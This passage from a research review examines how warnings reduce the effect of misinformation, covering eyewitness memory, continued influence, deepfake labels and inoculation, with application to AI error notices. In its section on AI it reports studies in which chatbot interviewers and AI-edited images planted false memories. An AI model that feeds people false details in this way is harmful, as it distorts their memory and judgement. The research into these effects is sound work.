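Enlightenment warnings produced the best results in the meta-analysis. After them, there was no statistically significant misinformation effect on original memory or false reports. These warnings also did significantly better than other warnings in the main analysis (p = 0.013 for original memory and p = 0.019 for false reports), but not in a more cautious version (p = 0.07 and p = 0.08).

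Only three papers had tested enlightenment warnings, and Blank was an author of two of them. The comparison was also between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. These warnings also combined an explanation with a definite statement that someone had planted errors. Someone can explain to a user why a language model sometimes invents references, but cannot tell them that the current answer contains errors.

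Discrediting the source, as Greene and colleagues did with the cadet, was no more or less effective than other post-warnings. This is a little surprising, because discrediting a source in advance can work very well. In 1980, Dodd and Bradshaw attributed a misleading account of a car accident to the driver's lawyer, and the misinformation effect almost disappeared. Readers knew from the start that the lawyer had a motive to mislead them, and the obvious statements to doubt were those that favoured the driver. Knowing that a cadet is inexperienced, or that a chatbot makes mistakes, does not help people decide which statements to doubt.

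Higham and colleagues compared specific and general warnings within a single study, which avoids comparing across different experiments. Their red and green question markings eliminated the misinformation effect on a test where people chose between two answers. Specific warnings also did better than general ones in a second experiment, where people had to recall the answer. There, people who received the specific warning even remembered original details better if the account had misdescribed them than if it had not, perhaps because the warning made them search their memories harder.

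Misled witnesses are often as confident in false details as in true ones, so their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The specific warning also removed this problem, but the general one did not. The first experiment does not show how much the general warning helped, because everyone in it received at least that warning. The misinformation effect that remained might have been larger without it. After reviewing this and other work, Loftus and colleagues conclude that both kinds of warning help, but that warnings about particular items help much more.

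Anderson and Michael (2020), in *Warnings Associated with a Distinctive Reminder Can Protect People from Misinformation*, ran three experiments to test whether a warning works better when people associate it with a distinctive reminder. These warnings helped, but no more than general warnings did. People who remember a warning still have to work out which details are false, whereas Higham's markings identified those details.

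### Warnings before and after the account

To test whether timing matters, researchers need to give the same warning to some people before the account and to others after it. Karanian and colleagues did this in an experiment first reported in 2020, in *Protecting memory from misinformation*. Participants watched a 22-minute burglary scene from the silent film *Rififi* and took a memory test. They then lay in a brain scanner, listened to a summary and took the test again. The summary described eight of the tested details correctly, eight incorrectly and eight vaguely. For example, the film showed a rope tied to an umbrella, but some people heard that it was tied to a bucket and others to "an object".

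Some participants received a warning before the summary, some after it, and some not at all. In the warning, the researchers said they did not know where the summary came from and were "unable to verify the accuracy of the narrative". They also told the warned participants to answer only from what they had seen in the film. Loftus and colleagues report that the warning improved memory by a similar amount whether it came before or after the summary.

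In Karanian and colleagues' experiment, forewarned people chose the right answer 59% of the time for details that the summary had misdescribed, compared with 37% for unwarned people. The false detail appeared in 29% of the forewarned group's answers and 52% of the unwarned group's. For details that the summary had mentioned vaguely, accuracy was 64% in the forewarned group and 63% in the unwarned group. The forewarning therefore reduced the accuracy lost to misinformation from 26 percentage points to 5, even though people were told only that the summary might be wrong.

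The experiment provides good evidence that the warning helped, but hardly any about whether it also made people less accurate on details that the summary had described correctly. Forewarned people scored 78% on these details and unwarned people scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. But the groups had only 21 and 22 people, respectively, and from the reported standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 10.

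It is unclear why the post-warning worked here but failed in 1982. One possible reason is that people saw the film but heard the summary, which made the two sources easier to tell apart. Another is that they were told to answer only from the film, so they knew what to do about possible errors.

### What a forewarning changes in the brain

The scans from the final memory test fit the idea that warnings affect source monitoring. Warned people showed more activity in brain regions involved in seeing, and less in regions involved in hearing, than unwarned people. People with more visual activity chose fewer false details, and those with more auditory activity chose more. The psychologist Elizabeth Race suggests in Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) that warnings influence whether people recall details from the accurate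 or the inaccurate source.

Karanian and colleagues (2024) examined scans from an earlier stage, when people were listening to the summary, to test two ideas about how forewarnings work. Warned people might notice the false details and store them along with their source, or they might pay less attention to the whole summary and so remember less of it.

They found some support for both. When the summary contained a false detail, forewarned people had more activity than unwarned people in the right inferior frontal gyrus, an area that other researchers have linked to remembering where information came from. The groups did not differ significantly there for accurate or vague details. Throughout the summary, forewarned people also had less activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex, which the researchers interpret as reduced attention. The researchers had also expected a difference in the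 hippocampus because of its role in forming memories, but they found none.

More activity in the right frontal area went with better later accuracy on the misdescribed details (r = 0.42), and more activity in the left frontal area went with worse accuracy (r = −0.32). However, the researchers calculated these correlations for forewarned and unwarned people together. Since the two groups differed in both brain activity and accuracy, correlations like these could appear even if activity and accuracy were unrelated within each group. The scans show that a forewarning changes how people process an account, but they are weaker evidence that these changes protect memory.

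The reduced attention seems at odds with the longer reading times in 1982, but the difference may be due to the tasks. Readers can slow down and look back at a suspicious sentence. People listening to a recording cannot, so they may listen less closely and react mainly when something contradicts the film. If an error notice had the same two effects, a user with no prior knowledge of the subject might pay less attention to the answer without noticing its errors.

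### Warnings that come a day late

Wulff and colleagues tested how long after misinformation a warning can be given and still work. Their participants had already taken one memory test before hearing the misleading account. In some experiments, such a test makes people more open to later misinformation, even though it might be expected to strengthen the original memory. Psychologists call this effect retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. One explanation is that recalling a memory makes it temporarily easier to alter. Another is that the test draws people's attention to the tested details, so they learn the false versions better.

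The participants watched the *Rififi* scene online. A day later, some took a memory test while others played a computer game. Everyone then listened to a summary with some false details. In the first experiment, the researchers warned half of them soon afterwards, in nearly the same words as in the scanner study. All the participants then typed their answers to a final test.

Among people who had taken the earlier test, the warning raised accuracy on misdescribed details from 23% to 36%. It had no significant effect on accuracy among those who had played the game, but the misinformation had barely affected them. Averaged over warned and unwarned people, this group got 40% of the misdescribed details right and 44% of the vaguely mentioned ones. Across both groups, warned people gave the false detail as their answer 30% of the time, compared with 42% for unwarned people.

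In the second experiment, the warning and the final test both came 24 hours after the summary, and the warning no longer helped people who had taken the earlier test. We could not tell from this experiment alone whether the late warning or the late test was responsible. But in *Warning Weakens Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility Only When it is Given Shortly After Misinformation*, Chan, O'Donnell and Manley had found that a prompt warning still helped when the final test came 48 hours later. The delay before the warning therefore seems to matter more than the delay before the test. Perhaps people can separate the summary from the film and remember that the summary is unreliable only if they are warned soon after the summary.

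This would be a good reason to put an error notice beside an answer rather than in terms of service or in a message the next day, but late warnings do not always fail. In about ten of the papers that Blank and Launay pooled, the warning came just before a memory test held one day to five weeks after the misinformation. The remaining misinformation effect was not reliably larger in these papers than in those with short delays. Late warnings may be a problem mainly for people who took a test first, although ten varied papers are too few to rule out a wider problem.

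The importance of earlier testing is uncertain. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 432 studies published between 1975 and 2022 with 51,845 participants, found no significant difference in the misinformation effect between experiments with and without an earlier test. It did confirm that post-warnings reduce the effect. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.66 standard deviations, but it varied so much between studies that the paper suggests treating it as a group of related effects. The same warning might then work against one of these effects and fail against another.

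Repetition is one source of this variation. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment by Eakin and colleagues in which an immediate post-warning worked when people had encountered the misinformation once, but not more than once. In a later experiment, general and item-specific warnings helped in both situations. People who discuss one problem with a chatbot at length may read the same false statement many times, so a warning that works against a statement read once may not be enough.

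### General warnings in harder tasks

In most of these experiments, a witness has to separate one event from one account of it, which is fairly easy. Smołka and Rubínová made this harder by using videos of four similar surveillance missions. Before the memory tests, they told half of the participants that "people's reports of events can sometimes include mistakes" and that they should rely on what they remembered of the first mission. The warning stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and participants had to confirm that they had read it. Its wording is probably the closest in these studies to an AI error notice, because it concerned reports in general rather than a particular witness.

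The warning helped only a little. In the multiple-choice test, people chose a false detail that had appeared in none of the missions 25% of the time without the warning and 16% of the time with it. When the false detail came from another mission, the warning made no real difference (17% without it, 16% with it). It did not significantly increase correct answers in any of the tests. People who rejected a false detail therefore did not reliably find the right one, even though all of them had seen it.

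The warning's failure in the recall tests is consistent with the meta-analysis, in which post-warnings did less to prevent false reports in recall tests than in recognition tests, although Blank and Launay cautioned that this difference could be due to chance. Smołka and Rubínová suggest that recalling details from one of four similar missions was too difficult for a warning to help, or that their general warning was too weak. There may also have been few errors to prevent, since even without the warning, only 6% to 11% of the recall answers about misdescribed details repeated the false detail.

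The warning may have had a different benefit. In an exploratory analysis, Smołka and Rubínová found that people tended to be overconfident in their answers, but somewhat less so if they had read the warning. The difference was clearest among answers given with medium confidence. If error notices had a similar effect, they could be useful even when users do not spot the error, because someone who is less sure of an answer has more reason to check it.

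Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, tested a general warning in a different task. Their 119 participants watched four films of minor crimes and tried to pick each offender from a set of photographs. Two days later, they had to explain their choices as if to a judge. For two of the four films, the experimenters showed them a face as their choice when they had actually picked a different face or nobody. Many people do not notice such a switch and justify a choice they never made. This is called choice blindness.

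One group began by reading a general warning that "procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification procedures". A second group read the same warning after explaining their choices, and a third received an enlightenment warning, also after explaining their choices. A control group received no warning. Compared with the control group, neither the general warnings nor the enlightenment warning significantly increased the share of switches that people eventually noticed.

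The forewarning may have helped people notice the switches sooner. Judging from the odds that Sagana and colleagues report, the forewarned group noticed about 30% of the switches immediately, compared with about 19% in the control group and 14% in each of the two groups warned later. The forewarned group's advantage was statistically significant over each of the later-warned groups, but not over the control group. However, none of these three groups had read a warning at that stage, so the differences among them are presumably chance. Together they noticed about 15% immediately, which suggests a real but modest benefit from the forewarning.

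People noticed far more switches when they received more specific information. At the end, the researchers told everyone that they had switched some faces for some participants, and asked which faces, if any, had been switched for them. People noticed 61% of the switches in total, three fifths of them only at that point. Some may have been guessing, or reluctant to speak up earlier. Still, many seem to have remembered enough to recognise a switch but did not use that memory until the researchers told them that switches had really happened.

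This may also explain why the enlightenment warning did badly. It asked people to imagine a court case in which a procedural error had put the wrong person on trial, and told them to rely on their own memory. It did not say that the experimenters had switched any faces. By the end, people given this warning had noticed about 50% of the switches, significantly fewer than the 68% noticed by people given the simple post-warning. Explaining how errors can arise is evidently not enough by itself. In the experiments where enlightenment worked, people also learned that there were errors.

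### False details from AI

Researchers have begun to repeat the misinformation experiment using AI systems to supply the false details. In 2024, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had chatbots interview people who had witnessed an event. Loftus and colleagues report that these interviews produced more false memories than a more conventional method did, and that the false memories persisted over time. In 2025, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed people images and later showed them AI-edited versions, or AI-generated videos based on them. In one example, the edit made an unsmiling woman smile, and many people remembered the smile as part of the original.

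Loftus and colleagues don't describe a warned group in either experiment, so the best evidence on how a warning might work comes from the older studies. A warning should be more likely to work with a chatbot interviewer than with most chatbot answers, because a witness has seen the event. Telling witnesses before the interview that the chatbot may describe the event wrongly, and that they should answer only from what they saw, would closely resemble the warning that worked in the *Rififi* experiment.

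Warnings will probably work less well against edited images. In the scanner study, warned people seemed to draw more on what they had seen and less on what they had heard, which helped because the false details were all in the spoken summary. An edited photograph also leaves a visual memory, so favouring visual memories would not help people reject it. The nearest comparison is Lindsay's 1990 experiment, in which people still reported some false details after a warning when the slides and the story were hard to tell apart.

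Researchers could test warnings in a chatbot interview with only a small change to the 2024 design. They could show some witnesses an error notice before the interview, give others a more specific warning, and give the rest no warning. If the chatbot described most details correctly, they could also count how many accurate details the warned witnesses reject.

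## Experiments on reasoning: influence that survives a warning

The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep reasoning from a claim after it has been withdrawn. Participants in experiments on this effect have no memory of the event to rely on, so their position is more like a chatbot user's than an eyewitness's is.

### The minibus accident

*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) is the best-known test of forewarnings in this design. The researchers had 125 psychology students read 14 short messages about a minibus crash. According to the fourth message, the passengers were elderly people on their way back to a nursing home. In the eleventh, four of the five groups read that the police now said the passengers were not elderly. After 15 minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered questions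 such as why the uninjured passengers had struggled to get up the embankment. A student who wrote that they were frail was still relying on the withdrawn claim. The researchers counted these references, to a maximum of 20.

Two of the groups read a warning before the story. One was a general warning that "the media sometimes does not check facts before publishing", with advice to read carefully. The other described the continued influence effect itself. It included two examples, the persistent belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and jurors' use of inadmissible evidence, and a request to answer "without relying on any outdated information". The researchers call this a specific warning because it was detailed, but "explanatory warning" is a clearer name, since it did not identify anything in the story as false. Another group got no warning but learned in the eleventh message that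 the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party. This gave them another explanation for the same events, since the players might have been drunk.

| What the students read | Average references to elderly passengers |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 |
| Retraction only | 4.04 |
| General warning, then retraction | 3.36 |
| Explanatory warning, then retraction | 2.12 |
| Retraction with the hockey players as an alternative | 2.22 |

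Compared with a retraction alone, the explanatory warning cut reliance on the false claim by nearly half, about as much as the alternative did. The general warning cut it by 17%, which was not statistically significant, but with only 25 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Among students who remembered the retraction, the general warning did reduce reliance significantly. That comparison is shaky because some groups had fewer than 20 students, and the students were selected by an answer they gave after the warning. Still, it makes sense that people can use a general warning only once they notice which claim it applies to.

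The warned students wrote as much as the others and recalled as many facts about the crash, so they had not simply become more reluctant to answer. But these results don't quite show that they could tell true information from false. The fact questions tested whether they remembered details such as the day of the accident, and students can remember a detail while doubting it.

In a second experiment, with 92 students, the researchers gave one group the explanatory warning and also told them about the hockey players. References to elderly passengers fell to an average of 1.04, but 17 of the 42 students in this group still made at least one. A comparison group who had read about hockey players from the start made none, so the remaining references must have come from the false claim. Distrust of the correction doesn't seem to explain them. The researchers asked 17 of the students whether they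 had believed the correction, and the seven who had doubts made about as many references as the ten who believed it (1.29 and 1.30 on average).

Another group in this experiment read the explanatory warning but no retraction. They made 4.64 references, not far below the 5.06 of the first experiment's unwarned students. This was sensible, since nothing in the story had become outdated. The result shows that the warning had helped the others use a correction when it came. A chatbot user who receives a false answer usually gets a warning but no correction.

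Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang also describe a 1999 study in which Johnson and Seifert asked people to think up other causes for an event after reading a retraction. People did so easily, but they relied on the withdrawn claim as much as before. An alternative seems to help only when the reader learns it as part of what happened. If so, a user who merely considers that a chatbot's answer might be wrong and imagines what else could be true gains much less than one who looks up the right answer.

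### Why late warnings help witnesses more than readers

The minibus students all received their warnings before the story. *How do forewarnings and post-warnings affect misinformation reliance?* (Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on whether timing matters, conducted at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków with 337 people in total. Before reading the false claim, some participants read a warning that they might be misled. Others read the warning between the claim and its retraction, or just before the final questions. The forewarning reduced reliance on the claim, but people who received either later warning relied on it about as much as people who received none.

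This looks like the old conclusion from the police cadet experiment. Blank and Launay overturned that conclusion for eyewitnesses when they found that warnings just before a memory test removed most of the misinformation effect. The two sets of results are compatible because a late warning has to achieve something different in each task.

For a witness, the late warning is the first sign that the account may be wrong. In the continued influence experiments, people have already learned from the retraction that a particular claim was wrong, so a warning just before the questions that some of what they read may have been misleading adds almost nothing.

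The two groups also need to do different things with the warning. A witness mainly has to remember where a detail came from. A reader who asks where the claim about elderly passengers came from will remember that it came from the police, who also supplied the correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang write that the reader has to keep track of the part a claim plays in their understanding of the event, and that its source matters less. By the time readers are questioned, they have already used the passengers' frailty to explain the slow rescue, the difficulty on the embankment and much else.

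The form of the questions may also contribute. Many of the successful eyewitness warnings came before tests where the right answer appeared on the page. The minibus students had to write their own explanations, which is more like a recall test. Smołka and Rubínová found no benefit from their late warning when witnesses had to recall details unaided.

It is less clear why the forewarning worked. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang argue that readers cannot treat the false claim differently when they first meet it, because nothing marks it as false, but that the forewarning helps them label it as wrong once the retraction arrives. If so, a warning placed between the claim and the retraction should also work, and in Kraków it did not. That result fits better with the idea that forewarned readers treat the whole story more cautiously from the beginning and rely less on any single claim. Schaper and Bayen's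 waterworks experiment also fits this idea, since a reporter's credibility mattered mainly to people who knew about it in advance. The evidence is thin, however, because experiments with groups of this size can miss a small effect.

A late intervention can work better than an early one. *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 657 and 427 participants, that measured people's attitudes and intentions. Corrections after the misinformation reduced its persuasive effects most, while corrections before it did not reduce them significantly. But a correction gives people far more information than a reminder that they may have been misled. Together with the Kraków results, this suggests that what people learn from a late message matters more than how late it comes.

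### How long the protection lasts

Even in Kraków, where the forewarning worked at first, forewarned people relied more on the false claim a week after the first test than they had initially, although they still remembered the retraction. In a follow-up with 441 people, *Do the protective effects last?*, Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues (2025) also gave readers an alternative explanation. Adding a forewarning to that explanation reduced reliance on the false claim further at first, but reliance again rose within a week. The pattern was similar, though less certain, when they added an inoculation message instead of a forewarning.

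They call this rise "reliance regression" to distinguish it from a return of belief. People can know that a claim is false, remember being told so, and still use it more when they reason about the event, so forgetting the correction cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of the rise may have little to do with warnings. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, the answers of people who had never read the false claim also moved towards it over a week. The researchers had chosen plausible claims, and they suggest that people who have forgotten the details of a report fall back on what seems likely. Forewarned readers may do the same. A shrinking gap between warned and unwarned people would therefore be stronger evidence of lost protection than a rise among forewarned people.

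*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* compares the timing of warnings more directly, using political news headlines and warnings given before, during or after the false ones. At first, people warned beforehand believed the false headlines less than people warned afterwards, and were not significantly swayed by whether a headline suited their politics. At the later test, the early warning reduced this political bias no more than the others did, and lowered belief only slightly more than simultaneous warnings did. The warning's timing did not affect ratings of the true headlines at either point.

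Warnings do not always lose their effect over time. People tend to find a statement truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Only half of what I'll tell you is true* (2020) found in three experiments that this effect was more than twice as large when people did not get a general warning beforehand that some statements would be false. The warning still made a difference three to six days later.

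The materials may explain the difference. Isolated statements do not depend on one another, so a person can doubt one and still believe the rest. People need a cause to make sense of a story about a crash or a fire, and they keep returning to the one they know. Many chatbot answers resemble these stories. Someone who accepts a chatbot's explanation for a grinding noise in their car may interpret every later noise in light of it.

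### Warnings on deepfake videos

A deepfake is a video in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they didn't. A warning that a video is a deepfake should be about as effective as a warning can be, because it is about one specific video and removes any reason to treat it as evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings, with 175, 275 and 223 participants.

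In the first two experiments, participants read about a fictional local official, John Carter, and then watched a minute of what looked like secret footage of him in a bar, admitting to taking a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by filming an actor and replacing his face with another actor's. For a control version, they used the original film but covered the incriminating words with noise from a slot machine. Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", the reasonable answer for someone with no evidence. They used the same scale to rate whether the video was a deepfake.

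Before the video, some people saw a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others saw a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". A short explanation of deepfakes followed both warnings. The researchers also showed the real film with each warning, so some people read that a genuine video was fake.

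The results of the second experiment were:

| Video | Warning | People | Guilt rating | Deepfake rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | None | 37 | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Fake | General | 40 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Fake | Specific | 34 | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 39 | 2.18 | 0.33 | 89.7% |
| Real | General | 39 | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82.1% |
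| Real | Specific | 38 | 1.29 | 0.97 | 65.8% |
| Control | None | 48 | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |

Without a warning, people could not tell the fake from the real film, and both convinced them that Carter was guilty. The specific warning lowered the guilt rating for the fake from 2.14 to 0.62, still above the control group's −0.29. By this measure, the warning removed a little over 60% of the fake's influence. The first experiment, which compared only the specific warning with the control film, had a similar result (0.87 against −0.40).

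The general warning lowered guilt ratings for the fake video almost as much as the specific warning did, but it did not make the video seem any more fake. It also lowered guilt ratings for the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49. People seem to have concluded that video in general proves less than they had thought, without becoming more suspicious of the one they watched. Clark and Lewandowsky see a risk of general cynicism about video and advise against general deepfake warnings.

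The general warning may still have helped people tell the fake film from the real one. In their data, it lowered ratings by 1.41 for the fake and by 0.69 for the real film. Perhaps people became more willing to act on small flaws that they would not have called proof of fakery. But the difference between the two drops is only about 0.7 points, and the margin of error, calculated from the reported test statistics, is roughly 0.8 either way. The warning may therefore only have made people stricter.

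The groups were also too small to compare the two warnings precisely. Guilt ratings for the fake did not differ significantly after the general and specific warnings, but the results are compatible with the specific warning being better by half a standard deviation or worse by almost as much. They therefore don't show that a general notice works as well as a label on the item itself.

In the third experiment, the researchers used a different kind of fake, a two-minute video made from scratch with generative AI. In it, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. Without a warning, 87.5% of viewers believed the story because of the video, and after a specific warning 56% still did. The researchers didn't include a control film this time, so some of the remaining belief could reflect how likely people find it that a vegan influencer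 would eat meat.

Many viewers may have doubted the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who said they thought the video was a deepfake. The 52 such people in the first experiment rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, the same as the whole warned group. More than half (28) gave the video's content as a reason for thinking him guilty. When they explained why they thought the video was fake, more of them mentioned something in it, such as visual flaws, than mentioned the warning.

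This result is striking, but the group that believed the warning seems to include people who had answered only "maybe yes". Someone who thinks a confession may be fake can reasonably think the man may be guilty. Ratings from people who were certain that the video was fake would be a better test.

Clark and Lewandowsky raise a more basic problem, which they call "nested fiction". Carter does not exist, so participants were judging a fictional man by a fake video of him. Few people watching a crime film decide that the murderer is innocent because an actor plays him. Some participants may likewise have treated the video as the experimenters' way of telling them what Carter had done. Participants' written explanations show no sign of this confusion, and the researchers think it unlikely to explain the results, but they do not rule it out. Viewers might find a fake video of a real person easier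 to dismiss because they have other information about that person, or harder if it fits what they already believe.

The video also affected judgments other than guilt. In the first experiment, warned viewers of the fake rated Carter 1.32 points less suitable for public office than the control group did, on the same scale. People can sometimes ignore discredited evidence when making one judgment but not another. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang cite a 1990 study by Schul and Manzury in which mock jurors ignored inadmissible testimony when judging a defendant's guilt but not when judging how aggressive he was. Researchers who ask only about the false claim can therefore overestimate how well a warning worked.

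### A larger test, with a less credible witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, avoided the problem of small groups by recruiting 1,250 people in Britain for each of two experiments, or about 250 per group. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident that had seriously injured a woman. All except a control group then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a supposed witness named a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. Before the clip, the warned groups spent at least five seconds on a notice that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false".

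In both experiments, the warning clearly reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than the control group did. The central finding of the earlier deepfake experiments therefore holds in much larger groups and for an accusation as well as a confession. However, the larger sample does not solve the problem of the nested fiction, since the accident, the politician and the witness were all invented.

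The researchers also tested whether a warning works better when viewers have a second reason to doubt the speaker. Other studies had found that people trust speakers with foreign accents less, so the researchers first gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent. Contrary to their expectation, viewers believed the Indian-accented witness slightly more, perhaps because British viewers noticed more faults in an artificial voice when they knew the accent well. The warning was about equally effective with both accents.

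In the second experiment, a voiceover described the witness before she spoke. Some viewers heard that she was a respected local doctor, and others that she was a publicity-seeking socialite with old convictions for fraud. Viewers believed the accusation less when it came from the socialite, but the warning reduced guilt ratings much more when the witness was the doctor. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the influence that the doctor had on viewers who got no warning.

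One likely reason is that the socialite had persuaded fewer people to begin with, so there was less influence for the warning to reduce. If so, adding reasons for doubt brings diminishing returns, but the result isn't evidence that the two reasons interfere with each other.

If the video is fake, the witness never made the accusation, so her honesty has no bearing on whether the accusation is true. Yet the reported statistics imply that her reputation still made a clear difference among warned viewers (F is about 25, where about 4 would be significant). Many of them must have kept treating her words as testimony. But the warning said only that the content was "likely" false, so a cautious viewer could reasonably give her words some weight in case the warning was wrong.

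Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers also keep relying on the misinformation because they have no other culprit. If they drop Whittaker from their account of the accident, they can't say who drove the car. The minibus students had the same difficulty until they learned about the hockey players.

The warning also made viewers find the voiceover less reliable, particularly when it praised the witness. This could be good judgment, since a narrator who vouches for a fake witness deserves suspicion, or the start of a wider distrust. The researchers showed each person only one video, so they could not tell which.

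### Discrediting a source afterwards

Discrediting the source of a false claim can reduce the claim's influence even after people have read it. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) gave 292 Americans five invented news articles each. In one, a researcher said that a blood pressure drug called Cendexyl also relieved the symptoms of menopause. A gynaecologist then corrected the claim, revealed that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, or did both. Participants later rated statements from 0 to 10, including one about whether health insurance should cover the drug. Higher scores meant more reliance on the claim.

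Reliance on the claim averaged 6.87 when nobody challenged it and 4.11 when the article did not contain it. It fell to 5.17 when people learned only about the conflict of interest, to 4.62 after a correction, and to 4.17 after both. Discrediting the source removed about 60% of the claim's influence, and the combination removed practically all of it. In a 2025 trial that tested discrediting AI as a source, Spearing and colleagues likewise found that eliminating an article's influence required a correction.

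This late intervention had little in common with the late warnings that failed in Kraków, so the results may not conflict. Ecker and colleagues' readers learned something new about a named source immediately after its claim, and the article told them to disregard what the source had said. They answered the questions within minutes. The Kraków participants received a reminder that they might have been misled, along with a retraction that was more informative than the reminder. The 2024 experiments didn't test anyone days later, and Ecker and colleagues suspect that the benefit may not last, because it depends on remembering who made the claim.

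A second experiment, with 564 people, is more relevant to AI notices. This time the source was either a person or a media outlet, and the discrediting statement described either a conflict of interest or a record of false claims. All four combinations reduced the claim's influence without eliminating it. A record of false claims removed about 58% of the influence when the source was an outlet and 70% when it was a person. Ecker and colleagues think people accept that an outlet that publishes a great deal will sometimes get things wrong. People may make the same allowance for a chatbot that answers questions all day, and so read "can make mistakes" as true of any busy source.

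The statements in that experiment were also much harsher than an error notice. People read that a source had a history of "false, unfounded, and misleading claims" and became less willing to believe its new claims on related subjects. The researchers did not measure whether readers could still recognise the source's accurate claims, so the drop in belief could be useful caution or blanket rejection.

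The kind of fault may matter too. Ecker and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Barnes and colleagues in which people believed a scientist's claims less after learning of a conflict of interest or fabricated data, which cast doubt on the scientist's honesty. Learning that the scientist was sloppy or had a degree from a university with low standards, which cast doubt only on competence, did not have this effect. An error notice also casts doubt only on competence. The police cadet warning did too, and it still helped as a forewarning, but its readers had seen the burglary for themselves.

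## Inoculation trials: what has to be added to a bare warning

Inoculation adds a weakened example and its refutation to a forewarning. Psychologists have run inoculation trials for more than sixty years, and others have tested warnings alone. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how much the example and refutation add to the warning's effect.

### McGuire's theory

The psychologist William McGuire wanted to protect "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and hardly anyone questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he argued that people avoid arguments against what they believe. They feel sure of a truism but have never had to defend it, so a strong attack can easily change their minds. He compared such people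 to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who needs a dose of weakened virus to build resistance.

According to inoculation theory, people first have to feel that their belief is open to attack, a reaction researchers call threat. They then see a counterargument too weak to persuade them, along with a refutation. Finally, they need some time to think of more arguments themselves.

*Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) stresses that threat is something the reader feels, not a sentence in the message. A forewarning that "people will try to change your mind" can produce that feeling, but so can an unexpected counterargument. Inoculation can therefore work without an explicit forewarning. The refutation shows people why one objection is wrong, and it may also teach them how to answer others. Some inoculated people later discuss the issue with friends, which seems to strengthen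 their resistance further.

McGuire tested part of the theory on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using four truisms about health. To defend the belief in yearly medical check-ups, for example, he wrote that it was obviously true but that people occasionally heard misguided attacks on it. He then raised two objections, one of which was that check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities, and refuted each in a paragraph. Other students read only arguments in favour of check-ups. The students then read an attack of about 600 words and rated their belief on a 15-point scale.

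| What the students read before the attack | Average belief after the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | 10.54 |
| Refutations of the objections used in the attack | 12.16 |
| Refutations of different objections | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments and refutations of different objections | 11.25 |

Students who read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.44. The refutations therefore prevented nearly 90% of the damage when the attack used the same objections, and none when it used new ones. McGuire notes that refutations in earlier studies had given some protection against new objections, though less than against familiar ones. His students may have had too little time to prepare, because they read the defence and the attack in the same two-hour session.

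Adding supporting arguments prevented about half of the damage from new objections. McGuire proposed that people normally find such arguments too obvious to bother with, and pay attention to them only after a refutation shows them that their belief is vulnerable. If he was right, people need both a reason to defend a belief and arguments to defend it with.

Surprisingly, students who read the refutations after the attack ended up at 12.31, about the same as those who read them beforehand. At least in this experiment, whether the refutation addressed the right objection mattered much more than whether it came before the attack.

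### How large the effect is

Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis had published in 1961. They recruited 679 students at Dutch universities and used two truisms, the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. Some students first read objections to these beliefs with refutations, some read only supporting arguments, and some read nothing. Two to seven days later, they all read a strong attack on each belief.

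Inoculated students' belief fell by 1.40 points on the 15-point scale, compared with 2.22 for students who had read nothing and 2.40 for those who had read supporting arguments. Inoculation therefore reduced the attack's effect by a little over a third, and it was still working days later.

The benefit is slightly smaller than these figures suggest. The inoculated students began 0.22 points below the group that had read nothing and finished 0.60 points above it. On antibiotics alone, inoculation was not significantly better than no preparation. The researchers excluded students whose belief was below 10 on either topic after the first session. The essays could have affected who fell below that cutoff, so the remaining groups may not have been perfectly comparable.

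In 2010 Banas and Rains combined the available trials in a meta-analysis. The average effect, as Fransen and colleagues report it, corresponds to about 0.43 standard deviations, so a typical inoculated person resisted the message better than about two thirds of people who had received no preparation. The advantage over people who had read supporting arguments was about half as large.

The figure of 0.43 does not show how much inoculation adds to a warning. The comparison group received neither a warning nor a refutation, so either could be responsible for the difference.

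### What a warning does alone

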